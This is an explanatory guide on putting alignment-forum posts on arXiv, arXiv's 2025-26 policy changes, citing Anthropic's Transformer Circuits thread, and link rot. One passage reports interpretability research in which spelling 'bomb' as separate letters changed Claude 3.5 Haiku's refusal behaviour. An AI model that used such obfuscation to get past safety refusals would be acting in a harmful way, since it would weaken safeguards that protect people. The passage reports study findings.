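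Endorsers need to have written several papers in the area, and arXiv counts only papers submitted between three months and five years ago. They check that the work suits the category and that the author knows the basics of the field, but they don't have to check that the work is correct. Someone whose post cites arXiv papers can ask the people who wrote them, while someone who cites only other posts has to search for an endorser. Brauner and Holmes offered to help forum authors with this.

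arXiv prefers LaTeX, and *Submission Guidelines* states that it won't take a PDF generated from LaTeX, only the source. By 2022, a LessWrong developer had nearly finished a tool that would have used LaTeX to turn any post into an academic-looking PDF. arXiv wouldn't accept those PDFs, but the developer thought the tool could supply the source as well. The guidelines also require the submission to include every figure, even if it is available through a link, so the interactive diagrams in the Transformer Circuits thread would have to become still images.

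A forum post usually needs other changes too. arXiv expects complete references, so a bibliography has to replace the links in the text. It also expects a fairly neutral tone, which means cutting personal asides and jokes.

After that a volunteer moderator, who holds the highest degree in their field, decides whether the paper is original and substantial enough to interest researchers. This isn't peer review, and the moderators don't send comments. They may also move the paper to a different category. *Appealing a moderation decision* sets out how authors can challenge a refusal, although one participant in the 2022 discussion claimed that moderators' decisions are final. In their appeal, authors have to describe the research, explain how it fits the category and attach the paper. In some cases arXiv won't consider an appeal until a journal has accepted the work.

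Once arXiv has announced a paper, the author can replace it with a new version but generally can't remove it. After the fifth version, arXiv allows one replacement a week. Forum writers who are used to correcting a post many times on its first day may want to make those corrections before submitting.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

arXiv has been trying to cope with a surge of papers, many of them written largely by AI. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own account of the problem. The previous doubling had taken eight years.

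Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review, as *Attention Authors* explains. This is the change that matters most for forum authors. Review articles (also called surveys) summarise existing research, and position papers argue for an opinion. Authors have to send proof of peer review with the paper. According to 404 Media, arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of reviews a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

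arXiv had never listed either type as work it accepts. Moderators used to let the good ones in at their discretion, as The Decoder explained, but they no longer have time to pick them out. Other sections of arXiv may adopt the same practice if they receive a similar flood of submissions.

On 21 January 2026 arXiv stopped treating a university email address as sufficient for a first submission. Ralph Wijers, chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish (Library Learning Space, 2026). Brauner's 2022 advice to use an academic address and perhaps skip endorsement is therefore out of date. For mathematics, automatic endorsement now requires both an institutional address and a claim to authorship of an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. A newcomer can get around this by writing the first paper with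 an established arXiv author and letting that person submit it.

The third change is a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Dietterich, by then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced it in May 2026 on X rather than on arXiv's site, as the librarian Aaron Tay noted. 404 Media reported his examples, which include invented references and leftover remarks from the model to the user.

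Dietterich said that after the ban an author could submit only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that only some returning authors face this condition, and that arXiv typically lifts it after three such papers. arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible.

This rule matters for mirroring because a language model can now do much of the conversion that took Rice 89 hours, including the bibliography. arXiv allows this if the authors disclose it. But the model may invent details when it turns in-text links into formal references, and an author who doesn't check each entry risks losing access to arXiv for a year.

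Finally, since 1 October 2026 nobody may submit more than two papers to arXiv in a calendar month or have more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The limit has not yet reduced total submissions. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,000 for October.

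The cap of two papers a month could affect forum authors, even though few of them write that many. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, says that rejected papers count towards the cap, so two failed attempts at the same paper, like Nanda's, could use up a month's allowance. An author with a sequence of ten posts would need at least five months to submit them separately, and arXiv may ask authors to combine similar papers anyway.

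The cap also weakens a suggestion from the 2022 discussion that the community pay one person to convert and submit everybody's posts. As the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, the limit applies to the submitter and not to all of a paper's authors, so one account could submit only 24 papers a year. arXiv also tells endorsers not to vouch for people who submit on behalf of others. A paid editor could still convert the posts, as long as the authors submit the results themselves.

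### Which posts can still go up?

arXiv doesn't have a rule for forum posts as such. What counts is the kind of work they contain, and the likely outcomes in its computer science section are roughly as follows:

| Kind of post | Prospects on arXiv |
|---|---|
| Experiment with methods and results | Good, after a full rewrite |
| Proof or formal model | Good, and mathematics or statistics may suit it better |
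| New conceptual framework | Uncertain |
| Opinion or argument for a policy | Peer review has to come first |
| Literature survey | Peer review has to come first |
| Research agenda | Poor |
| Short update or partial result | Poor, unless the author combines several |
| Reply to an arXiv paper | Possible, as a formal comment |
| Reply to another forum post | Poor |

The rows on agendas and short updates are based on *Policies for specific content types*, which lists proposals for future research and "very short work" among the things arXiv typically refuses. It also lists undergraduate research, which rules out some of the work that students post on the forums.

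The same policy allows comments on other papers, which need not stand alone as articles. With rare exceptions, the original paper has to be on arXiv, and each author can submit only one comment per paper. A LessWrong post critiquing an arXiv paper could therefore be put on arXiv as a comment, but a post critiquing another post usually could not. A debate that took place entirely between posts would have to be rewritten as a new, self-contained paper.

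Conceptual work is the hardest to categorize. The Goodhart paper offered a classification that other researchers could use, which a moderator today might well see as a research contribution. Carlsmith's report argues for a conclusion about existential risk, so it looks more like a position paper, however long and careful it is. The October 2025 rule doesn't affect research on the social effects of technology, so "Computers and Society" remains open to studies with findings. It is less clear how moderators would treat an argument without data or theorems. Several of the conceptual pieces that Brauner wanted on arXiv in 2022 might now need a journal's approval first.

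Kirchner's team found that the theoretical side of the field relied on the forums more than the applied side did, so arXiv has become most restrictive toward the kind of work that was most likely to be missing from it. An experimental paper can still be posted to arXiv before peer review, but a conceptual essay may have to wait until afterward, and by then arXiv is no longer its quickest route to a stable reference.

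### Does an early arXiv copy bring more citations?

Manheim thought that arXiv gave the Goodhart paper useful exposure, and its 57 citations are more than most forum posts have in Google Scholar. But nobody knows how many the post would have received if it had stayed on the forum, and he and Garrabrant extended it as well as moving it to arXiv. The two later papers Manheim mentioned, including Rice's, had no citations in Google Scholar a year after he posted them.

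In a larger 2007 study of ordinary papers, Philip Davis and Michael Fromerth compared 2,765 articles from four mathematics journals. Those with an arXiv copy had 35% more citations, or about one extra citation each. They found no sign that earlier availability caused the difference, but some evidence that authors were more likely to put their better papers on arXiv.

The gap was larger in computer science. Sergey Feldman, Kyle Lo and Waleed Ammar reported in 2018 that papers posted on arXiv before a leading conference accepted them had 65% more citations in the following year than papers posted afterwards. They adjusted for the conference, the authors' standing and the time each paper had been on arXiv. They could not adjust for the authors' own opinion of their work, and people may be quicker to post the results they are proudest of. Feldman, Lo and Ammar said the finding was not causal.

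Yanai Elazar and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2023 study of whether posting a paper early helps it get into ICLR. They assumed that early posting doesn't affect later citations, so they could use the difference in citations between early-posted papers and others to estimate and correct for differences in quality. After this correction, early posting had at most a small effect on acceptance, and well-known authors gained no more from it than others did.

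The assumption is debatable, because it fails if early posting brings lasting citations, as many people hope. All three studies also dealt with papers written for journals or conferences. None compared a paper on arXiv with the same work on a forum, where Scholar may not count the citations. A forum author is fairly certain to gain from better counting, since indexes can match citations to an arXiv number. A gain from extra readers is plausible, but the 65% figure is a poor guide to its size.

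### Other repositories

Work that arXiv rejects can still get a permanent identifier elsewhere. Byrnes was content with OSF, which hosts both individual projects and preprint servers run by particular disciplines. One of those servers, SocArXiv, covers the social sciences, so it would suit an essay on AI governance better than one on the theory of agents. Under its *Moderation Policy*, SocArXiv accepts essays, reviews, critiques and comments on other work, including several types that arXiv's computer science section now rejects. Moderators aim to deal with each paper within three days, and they ban people who submit AI-written papers without original content.

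Zenodo, a general repository run by CERN, is the least selective of the main options. Anyone with an account can deposit a report, a dataset or a saved copy of a web page and receive a DOI. Each new version gets its own DOI, so a reference can identify the exact text cited. But Zenodo does hardly any screening, so its DOIs are not evidence of quality. People who follow arXiv's daily announcements also won't see the deposit there.

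PhilPapers, which Google Scholar also covers, suits conceptual alignment work because its subject is philosophy, where essays are a normal form. A participant in Brauner's discussion recommended it as more lenient than arXiv.

Some universities offered their own repositories for papers excluded by arXiv's new rule. Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invited computer scientists to deposit reviews and position papers that arXiv would no longer take, and promised them a DOI immediately. The offer is open only to Stanford authors. Independent researchers, who are also the most likely to have trouble finding an arXiv endorser, would have to use Zenodo or OSF or find a co-author at a university.

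## How is the web-only Transformer Circuits thread cited?

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes first on its own website, the Transformer Circuits thread, and has also put some of its papers on arXiv. The site has no DOIs or outside editor, but other researchers often cite it as a journal because the team presents it as one in its suggested citations. This works fairly well for the long papers but badly for the short updates published alongside them.

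### From a journal to a company website

The word "thread" comes from Distill, an online machine learning journal known for interactive articles. In March 2020 Distill opened the Circuits thread, a collection whose authors wanted to explain a vision network of about 10,000 neurons by going through the neurons and the connections between them. A single circuit, a small group of connected neurons that does one job, was an unusually narrow topic for a machine learning paper, so the editors invited short articles, along with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields.

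Distill gave the collection a DOI ending in 00024 and each article the same DOI with a number added. The DOI for the opening article, *Zoom in* (Olah and colleagues, 2020), ends in 00024.001, and the one for *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) ends in 00024.006. Readers could therefore use a permanent identifier to cite either the whole project or one part of it.

The labels helped because other details in the references could mislead readers. *Curve Circuits* dates from 2021, but its web address contains 2020, the year the thread began. The suggested citation for the whole thread also gives 2020, although new articles appeared until April 2021. Distill warned that the author list might grow. The list was supposed to be alphabetical, but Egan and Lim come last, after Voss, presumably because they joined later.

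The editors paused Distill in July 2021, partly because the volunteers were burnt out. They also argued that most papers would do better if their authors published them independently (Distill, 2021). Authors could move faster, work outside the scope of existing journals and use interactive diagrams, which arXiv did not support because it only supported PDFs. They gave the example of the researcher David Ha, who had used Distill's free template to publish papers on their own websites.

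Anthropic's site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, opened that December. The team explains on the home page that it would previously have submitted its work to Distill, but copied Ha's approach because the journal was on hiatus. It also thought that interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles. The hiatus was not entirely imposed on the team, since Chris Olah, who led the first paper on the new site, had helped to write the announcement that paused Distill.

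### What the team gained and lost

The benefit of interactive figures is clearest in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small model the team studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Ideally, each feature responds to only one thing.

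On the website, readers can browse the features from 90 training runs and see which ones are active at each point in 25 texts. They can therefore check the paper's claim that the typical feature makes sense to a human against features they pick themselves, whereas a printed paper could show only preselected ones.

The website also has no page limit. Machine learning conferences usually allow about ten pages of main text. When the first author included the work in his Harvard thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), the chapter ran from page 71 to 157 and had 61 figures. Two of them show the feature browser and how to search it, but readers can't use the browser in the PDF.

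Publication and revision can both be quick. The team released a set of short results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) on 29 April 2025 and three days later added a discussion of two related papers that Neel Nanda had pointed out.

In exchange, the team gave up Distill's DOIs, so its articles are not included in DOI-based citation counts. It also gave up an outside editor, but that role was limited in Distill's thread. Earlier contributors decided whether to include a new article, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Anthropic's team has kept some of the checking that Distill arranged. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) thank five people for detailed feedback in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and the page has a section for comments and replications.

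That section includes a correction. After publication, the team found that a bug in its own matrix multiplication software had made one diagram inaccurate. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between the model's components, and the team published both versions so readers could compare them. A peer reviewer would probably have missed the bug too, but a journal's editor can insist on a correction, whereas on Anthropic's site the authors decide whether to make one.

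Distill had also been a neutral venue. Its editors feared that an article on one organisation's blog would look like that organisation's property, and that co-authors elsewhere might be less willing to take part. Anthropic gave the thread a separate domain and allowed for collaborations with other institutions. By late 2026, though, the pages had a link to Anthropic above the thread's name. An outsider who sees only "Transformer Circuits Thread" in a reference can't tell that a company published the work, often about its own models, so it is worth adding "Anthropic".

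### Papers, notes and updates

The thread has published several kinds of material since it began in December 2021, when its first items included a long paper, a set of exercises, descriptions of two software tools and some videos. In Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the team asked viewers to treat the videos like talks on early results at a research group meeting, and noted that the paper had already superseded the first couple.

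Since May 2023 the team has also published collections of short results under the title "Circuits Updates". RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated account that relays the site's feed, lists 19 up to June 2026. None appeared between the November 2025 and May 2026 updates, although people call them monthly. The month in the title can differ from the month of publication. The August 2024 update, for example, came out on 6 September, so the full publication date is safer in a reference than the month alone.

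Anthropic's team begins *Circuits Updates* (2024) by asking readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting "rather than a mature paper". The updates still used this wording in October 2026. The team expects to develop some of the ideas into papers, but others are minor points it will probably never write up, so anyone who wants to cite one of those can't count on a better source appearing later.

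Some of the results are also more important than the request suggests. *Towards Monosemanticity* fixed the length of each feature's direction at one and periodically reset features that had stopped responding to anything. The April 2024 update reported a better training method, which let the directions have any length and multiplied the penalty on each feature's activity by that length. With this and several other changes, fewer than 1% of features were inactive at the end of training, so the team stopped resetting them. A researcher who used the new method but cited only the 2023 paper would be citing the wrong method.

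An update can even cast doubt on a paper. According to the team's March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model refused to help make a bomb once it had recognised that the request was about making one. A month later, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey reported in an update that when they spelled out "bomb" as separate letters, the model refused even to explain how to detect a bomb, and their trace of its internal activity showed no feature specific to making bombs. They wrote that this seemed to contradict the paper's explanation, and they couldn't find the root cause. Anyone who relies on the paper's account of refusals should also cite the update as a preliminary result.

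The team also publishes shorter articles, called notes or preliminary notes, that fall between its papers and its updates. Later papers sometimes depend on them. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that exist only because a network has packed many features into a small space. They take their definition of these connections from a July 2025 note, so a rule against citing notes would have left them without a source for their central term.

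Each item in an update has its own title and authors, so a reference to the update as a whole credits nobody in particular. The April 2024 page has job openings and an essay on the history of heat as well as research. It is better to treat the item like a chapter in a book:

```
@misc{conerly2024training,
  author = {Conerly, Tom and Templeton, Adly and
            Bricken, Trenton and Marcus, Jonathan
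            and Henighan, Tom},
  title  = {Update on how we train {SAEs}},
  howpublished = {In Circuits Updates -- April 2024,
            Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic},
  year   = {2024},
  note   = {Preliminary result. (address)}
}
```

("SAEs" are sparse autoencoders.) When an update has a linked table of contents, the address to give for an item is its link there, which goes directly to the item.

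Sometimes it is better to cite the post an update refers to than the update itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Their item is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to a LessWrong post for the details and experiments, so a paper that uses the method should cite that post. One of the improvements they borrowed came from another LessWrong post.

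The site's newest item, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is a statement of plans, which shows how varied the site's contents have become. In the update, published on 3 December, Lindsey explains that the team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. The update is a good source for what the team intends to do, but a reference list shouldn't present it as an article with findings.

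### Which papers also have another version?

The team has mirrored some of its papers on arXiv, with delays ranging from about a week to six months. These five show the range:

| Paper | Date on the thread | Other full version |
|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | 22 December 2021 | None known |
| *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* | 8 March 2022 | arXiv, September 2022 |
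| *Toy Models of Superposition* | 14 September 2022 | arXiv, September 2022 |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | 4 October 2023 | Chapter in Bricken's thesis, March 2025 |
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | 29 October 2025 | arXiv, January 2026 |

There is no obvious rule for which papers are put on arXiv. All five papers report original research, and the two without arXiv copies are among the team's best-known work. A paper can also be added to arXiv long after people have started to cite it, so it is worth searching there for the title before finishing a reference list.

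The introspection paper is dated 2025 on the thread and 2026 on arXiv, so authors who cite different versions will give different years, and an index may then treat the versions as two works. Citing the arXiv number and adding the original date avoids most of the confusion and shows when the team first published the result.

The thesis chapter gives *Towards Monosemanticity* the page numbers and fixed text that the website lacks, but a reference to the thesis alone would name only one of the paper's 24 authors. The chapter is a poor replacement for the original while the site is up, but it would be a useful backup if the site disappeared.

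### What the references look like

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* ends with two suggested citations. The short one consists of "Elhage, et al.", the title, the name of the thread and the year. The other is a BibTeX entry that describes the paper as a journal article, with "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal. The entry has no DOI, volume or page numbers, and its "note" field contains the web address, so even BibTeX's original styles print it.

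Other people's references vary in what they keep:

| Who made the reference | Work | How it describes the source | Address | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *A Mathematical Framework* | Journal article | In full | All 25 |
| Data Leverage References | *A Mathematical Framework* | Article in the thread | None | First 10 |
| Goodfire | *Circuit Tracing* | Thread named as the venue | Link | All 27 |
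| Setpal | *Towards Monosemanticity* | No description | Slightly shortened | None |

The online bibliography Data Leverage References lists *A mathematical framework for transformer circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) with only its first ten authors and doesn't indicate that there were more. Olah is missing, although he led the project, because his name came last. The entry is also marked "Not found in external databases". If the paper had a DOI or an arXiv number, the bibliography could have fetched the full author list automatically.

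*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, cites a 2025 thread paper more carefully, naming all 27 authors. By contrast, Setpal's (2024) *Introducing Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of slides for students at Purdue University, gives only web addresses in its footnotes. This is normal for slides, whose audience can click on the links, but someone reading a printout gets neither authors nor dates for the cited work.

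Some authors instead add details that don't exist. Published papers often cite *A Mathematical Framework* as volume 1, issue 1, page 12 of the Transformer Circuits Thread, which has no volumes, issues or page numbers. The numbers make the reference look complete, so authors who copy it from one another's bibliographies have little reason to check it.

*Towards Monosemanticity* also has more than one plausible address. The feed gives the path as:

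`/2023/monosemantic-features/index.html`

Setpal left off the last part. Anthropic also posted a summary of the paper at two addresses on its main website. One copy, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), is dated 5 October, a day after the paper. The other, *Towards monosemanticity*, has the same text but a lowercase "m" in the title. The summary has an "Abstract" heading and a link to the paper, so a hurried reader could easily cite it by mistake. It contains none of the evidence, so the address on the thread is the one to use.

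The paper marks its first five authors, Bricken, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Adam Jermyn, as core contributors. Shortening the author list to "Bricken et al." leaves out four of them. This also happens with conference papers, but an index that has a full record of the work can still credit everyone. If an index has only the shortened reference, the remaining authors may get no credit.

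### A natural comparison, and why it is hard to use

Another group, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, posted a paper on the same method, "Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models", on arXiv in September 2023, and it appeared at ICLR the following year. Anthropic's paper came out less than three weeks after the arXiv version, mentions it and says that the group had investigated the approach independently. Both groups trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and argued that the resulting features were easier to interpret than the models' neurons.

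Comparing the two papers' citation counts doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the groups that published them also differ. Anthropic is a famous laboratory and promoted its paper on its main website, while Cunningham's group was small and worked outside the large AI companies. Even if the web-only paper had more citations, Anthropic's reputation could be making up for citations lost by not having an arXiv copy.

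The papers also differ in substance. Anthropic's is much longer and includes the interactive browser and an appendix of advice on training sparse autoencoders, so people who only want to use the method have a reason to cite it. Cunningham's group used Pythia-70M, which anyone can download, so other researchers could build directly on the group's experiments. The two groups soon overlapped, with Cunningham co-writing Anthropic's updates by April 2024 and later co-authoring *Circuit Tracing*.

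A comparison across two indexes would be more informative than a comparison within one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on the same day Google Scholar lists 1,000 citations for each paper, while Semantic Scholar lists 800 for Cunningham's and 500 for Anthropic's. Anthropic's fame can't easily explain why its count is half as high in Semantic Scholar while Cunningham's is only a fifth lower, because the laboratory is equally famous whichever index is used. A more likely explanation would be that Semantic Scholar is worse than Google Scholar at matching references to a web page. But the difference could also arise because Google Scholar includes more informal documents, which may be especially likely to cite the thread.

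Checking individual papers would remove most of that doubt. Many researchers cite the two works together, often in the same sentence. Someone could take a few hundred papers that have both in their reference lists and record how often each index counts one citation but misses the other. Every paper would have cited both works, so neither fame nor quality could affect the result.

That test would measure only the citations that indexes miss. It couldn't show whether an arXiv copy would have brought *Towards Monosemanticity* more readers, because researchers who never came across the paper wouldn't be in the sample. The papers that Anthropic posted to arXiv late could partly answer this question. *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* was only on the thread for six months, and the introspection paper for more than two. Citations to a new paper usually rise during those months, so a jump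 after the arXiv date would be evidence of an arXiv effect only if similar papers that stayed only on the thread didn't show the same jump.

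## What happens to a citation when the page moves, changes or disappears?

Someone who follows a web reference a few years after publication may get an error message or find that the page no longer contains what the author cited. *Scholarly Context Not Found* (Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2014) calls the first problem "link rot" and the second "content drift". Web-only work is vulnerable to both because no journal or preprint server holds another copy.

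A changed page is harder to notice than a missing one. A server normally returns an error code such as 404 for a missing page, but, as *SemLink* (2026) points out, it returns the success code for a page that has only changed. A program that checks a bibliography for dead links will therefore miss the change, and so will a human reader who has no old copy to compare.

### How often do cited links fail?

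Klein and colleagues extracted over a million references to ordinary web pages from science, technology and medicine articles published between 1997 and 2012. They left out links to journal articles, which usually have DOIs. Readers could no longer fully recover the web pages cited in one article in five, or in seven in ten of the articles that cited any web pages. Social Science Space's *the digital scholar reference rot and link decorations* (2015) reports that 13% of web references in the newest arXiv papers no longer worked, compared with 22% for the publisher Elsevier and 14% for the biomedical archive PubMed Central.

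Newer studies mostly test links to code and data. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) covers arXiv papers, and *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) covers the code and datasets that go with software engineering papers. *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025) includes results from Escamilla and colleagues, who tested links to GitHub and three similar sites. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) collects figures for the web in general from the Pew Research Center and Old Dominion University. The oldest figures below come from Lawrence and colleagues, who tested 67,577 addresses in May 2000. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* describes their test.

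| Links tested | Year of the paper or page | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science articles (Lawrence and colleagues) | 1994 and 1999 | 53% and 23% |
| Data and methods links in arXiv papers (*The Rise of Open Science*) | 2011 and 2021 | About 15% and under 5% |
| Software engineering code and data (*Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications*) | 2017 and 2022 | 29.8% and 4.8% |
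| Links from papers to code-hosting sites (Escamilla and colleagues) | 2007 to 2021 | 6% |
| General web pages (Pew) | 2013 | 38% |
| Addresses in the Internet Archive's index (Old Dominion) | 1996 to 2021 | About 65% |

Links in technical papers seem to last longer than they used to. In 2000, more than half of the six-year-old links in computer science articles were dead, while the 2023 study found problems with only about 15% of links that were roughly twice as old. However, the two studies tested different kinds of links, and failure rates depend heavily on the type of host. In the software engineering study, 32.6% of links to temporary drives and 11.8% of links to personal homepages had failed, compared with 9.4% of links overall. A GitHub link fails only if the owner deletes or hides the repository.

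The newest figures look worse but are hard to interpret. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to find the code link in papers accepted by five machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2021 to 2025, then tried to download each repository. About 11,000 of roughly 42,000 attempts (26%) failed. Sometimes the model had picked the wrong link, but Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the address in the paper was usually unreachable. Downloads failed slightly less often for papers from 2021 (27%) than for papers from 2025 (30%), so age does not appear to be the main cause. Many of these repositories were probably never public.

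None of these studies reports a separate rate for forum posts. A post on LessWrong is more like a GitHub repository than somebody's university homepage, since a team maintains the site and the author doesn't have to pay for a domain. That is a reason to expect a fairly low rate of link rot, but it also means one mistake by the team can break thousands of links at once.

### How much do the surviving pages change?

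Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, used the same million references to measure drift. They searched 19 web archives for the copies of each page made just before and just after the citing article came out. If the text of the two copies matched perfectly on four measures of similarity, they assumed the citing author had seen the same text. Only about 30% of the references passed this test. In August 2015 they compared the archived text with the live page, wherever one still existed, and found that 76% of 241,091 pages had changed.

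The three-quarters of web references that had drifted were not necessarily useless, because any difference in the text counted as drift. A new comment under an unchanged blog post could be enough. By a looser standard, a similarity score above 80 out of 100, about 70% of the pages cited in arXiv papers from 2012 were still close to the original, as were about 60% of those cited in papers from 2009. Roughly a third of all the references pointed to a site's front page, which its owner is likely to update. A dated forum post should change less than a front page.

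However, the test left out pages that were already changing when the article appeared, and those may well have kept changing fastest. A later study of references in theses found about 50% content drift and 23% link rot, according to *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026).

### How a LessWrong address works

"Exploiting EDT", an old post about decision theory, has this address after the name of the site:

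`/posts/5bd75cc58225bf0670374e7d/exploiting-edt`

The long string in the middle of a post's address identifies the post. The words at the end come from the title and only help readers, so an existing link still works if the author changes the title. Those words can be out of date, so a reference should take its title from the page, not the address. A link to a single comment has the post's address followed by "commentId" and a second string. A reference to a comment should use that link and name the commenter.

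The Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong use the same identifier under their own domain names. If a GreaterWrong link stops working, the reader can usually fix it by changing only the domain name. LessWrong makes some of these changes itself. A commenter on *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform* noticed that it turned an Alignment Forum link into a LessWrong link when displaying a comment. This doesn't harm readers, but it gives indexes one more version of the link to match.

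A post's link leads to the latest text, so if the author has removed a quoted sentence, the quotation will look like a mistake or an invention. If the author deletes the post, the identifier no longer helps readers find it. GreaterWrong does not help either, because it shows material from the same database.

Deletion can also remove discussion of the research. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that replications, negative results and criticisms of interpretability papers often appear only in forum posts, social media threads and chat servers, all of which can be deleted. A reader may then find the original paper but not the reply that explained what was wrong with it. LessWrong users have disagreed about what should happen to comments under a deleted post, since keeping them preserves the argument but also leaves traces of something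 the author wanted to remove.

### What happened when sites moved?

Redirects can fail, as they did for the Agent Foundations Forum. "Exploiting EDT" was item 32 there, and its address ended in `/item?id=32`. When the Alignment Forum replaced the older site, the LessWrong team set up redirects, which had to send readers to the new domain and translate the number 32 into the new identifier. At some point the translation stopped working. Readers reached the Alignment Forum but landed on an address that didn't exist there, and links in many decision theory posts broke.

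In Hebbar's thread, a developer replied to the complaint that he had definitely set up a redirect and that something had probably broken in the previous few months. The team then fixed the links, including those to comments. Nobody had moved or deleted any posts, but the links stayed broken until a reader complained.

LessWrong changed software in 2018. The new version ran temporarily under the name LesserWrong, and established users voted on whether it should take over the main domain. In *Leaving beta*, the team promised that a move would not break old incoming links. Posts on the old site had addresses beginning with `/lw/` and a short code, and the current site forwards these to the new ones. Anyone who finds an old address in a bibliography should follow it and cite the address it leads to.

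Arbital was a wiki with extensive writing on AI alignment, much of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The project ended in 2017, and by the time the LessWrong team imported its public pages in early 2025, the original site was slow and sometimes didn't load. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* said the old addresses would redirect once Yudkowsky had approved the result, probably within a few weeks. If an old link still fails, GreaterWrong has a mirror made years earlier, and an independent copy gives the original address, author and dates at the top of each page. For example, its entry for Andreev (2015), in *Arbital*, dates the page to March 2015 and its last update to August 2016.

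For the Arbital pages imported to LessWrong, changed content is a bigger risk than broken links, because LessWrong users can still edit the pages. The LessWrong team set a higher bar for changes to the best pages, particularly those in a single author's voice. A page can also have several "lenses", which are alternative treatments of the topic in separate tabs, possibly by different people. A citation should link to the particular lens and give the date of the version, so that readers can use the edit history to see what has changed since.

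The EA Forum is making a similar move. In June, Etherington (2026) announced in *EA Forum Update* that the forum was migrating to a new codebase and now had less than one full-time engineer. The old code was expensive to run and hard to repair, so keeping it was also risky. But redirects need attention long after a move, as the Agent Foundations case shows, and a team that small may not notice when one breaks.

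Company websites change too, usually without an announcement. Anthropic used to put research summaries under `/index/` and now puts them under `/research/`. In November 2026, an old address for Anthropic's summary of an interpretability update still worked, but other old links may not. OpenAI has at different times used `/blog/`, `/research/` and `/index/` for its research posts, so links in older papers are worth testing before copying them.

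The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, closed in April 2024. Its website was on the university's domain, and the institute no longer has staff to answer complaints about broken links. Some of its reports are easier to trace than a blog post because they have report numbers. Eric Drexler's "Reframing Superintelligence", for instance, is number 2019-1, which readers can search for without the address. For pages without a report number, a dated copy in a web archive is the safest thing to cite.

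### Which remedies work?

A good redirect is the best outcome for readers, who may not even notice that the page has moved. But only the owner of the old domain can provide one. A redirect also doesn't prevent drift, since it takes readers to the current version of the page, which may differ from the one cited.

A web archive can help with both problems. The largest is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of pages. When the Internet Archive checked Pew's sample of 5.4 million addresses, 26% no longer worked. The Wayback Machine had copies of more than half of those, so only about 10% of the whole sample was neither online nor archived. Another 18% were still online but had no archived copy. Coverage was worse for older pages, and the archive had only about 38% of the dead general web pages from 2013. The Internet Archive checked only whether a copy existed, not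 whether it contained the right text.

Authors can save a page when they cite it, using the archive's "Save Page Now" service. They should then open the copy to check it, because the archive has trouble with pages that rely heavily on JavaScript, block automated visitors or require a login. A forum post is mostly text and should save well, but a collapsed comment thread may not. In a saved copy of an interactive article from the Transformer Circuits thread, the figures may stop working even if the text is intact.

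Perma.cc, which grew out of a proposal to stop links in legal citations from failing, copies a page on request and gives the copy a short address. But the copy lasts only as long as the service. WebCite, an earlier archive built for scholarly references, later stopped accepting new pages. Even while it was running, Jones and colleagues found its copies harder to check than those in other archives, partly because it allowed very few automated requests a day. It is safer to save an important page in two archives and to print the original address as well as the archived one. If a short address stops working because its service has closed, a reader can still look up the original address in other archives.

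Robust Links, a scheme from some of the same researchers, builds this into the link. Each link includes the original address, the address of the archived copy and the date, so the reader can choose between the live page and the archived one. This works well on web pages but doesn't help someone reading a printout, who needs the same details in the reference.

A citation is more stable if it includes a DOI for a deposited copy. The author of a post can save it as a PDF, deposit it in a repository such as Zenodo and add the DOI to the original page. Anyone else generally needs the author's permission before depositing a public copy. A DOI still depends on publishers and repositories keeping their entries up to date. Jones and colleagues note that these organizations have good reasons to do so, while the owner of an ordinary website often doesn't. An index may list the deposited copy separately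 from the original post, so the author should tell readers which version to cite.

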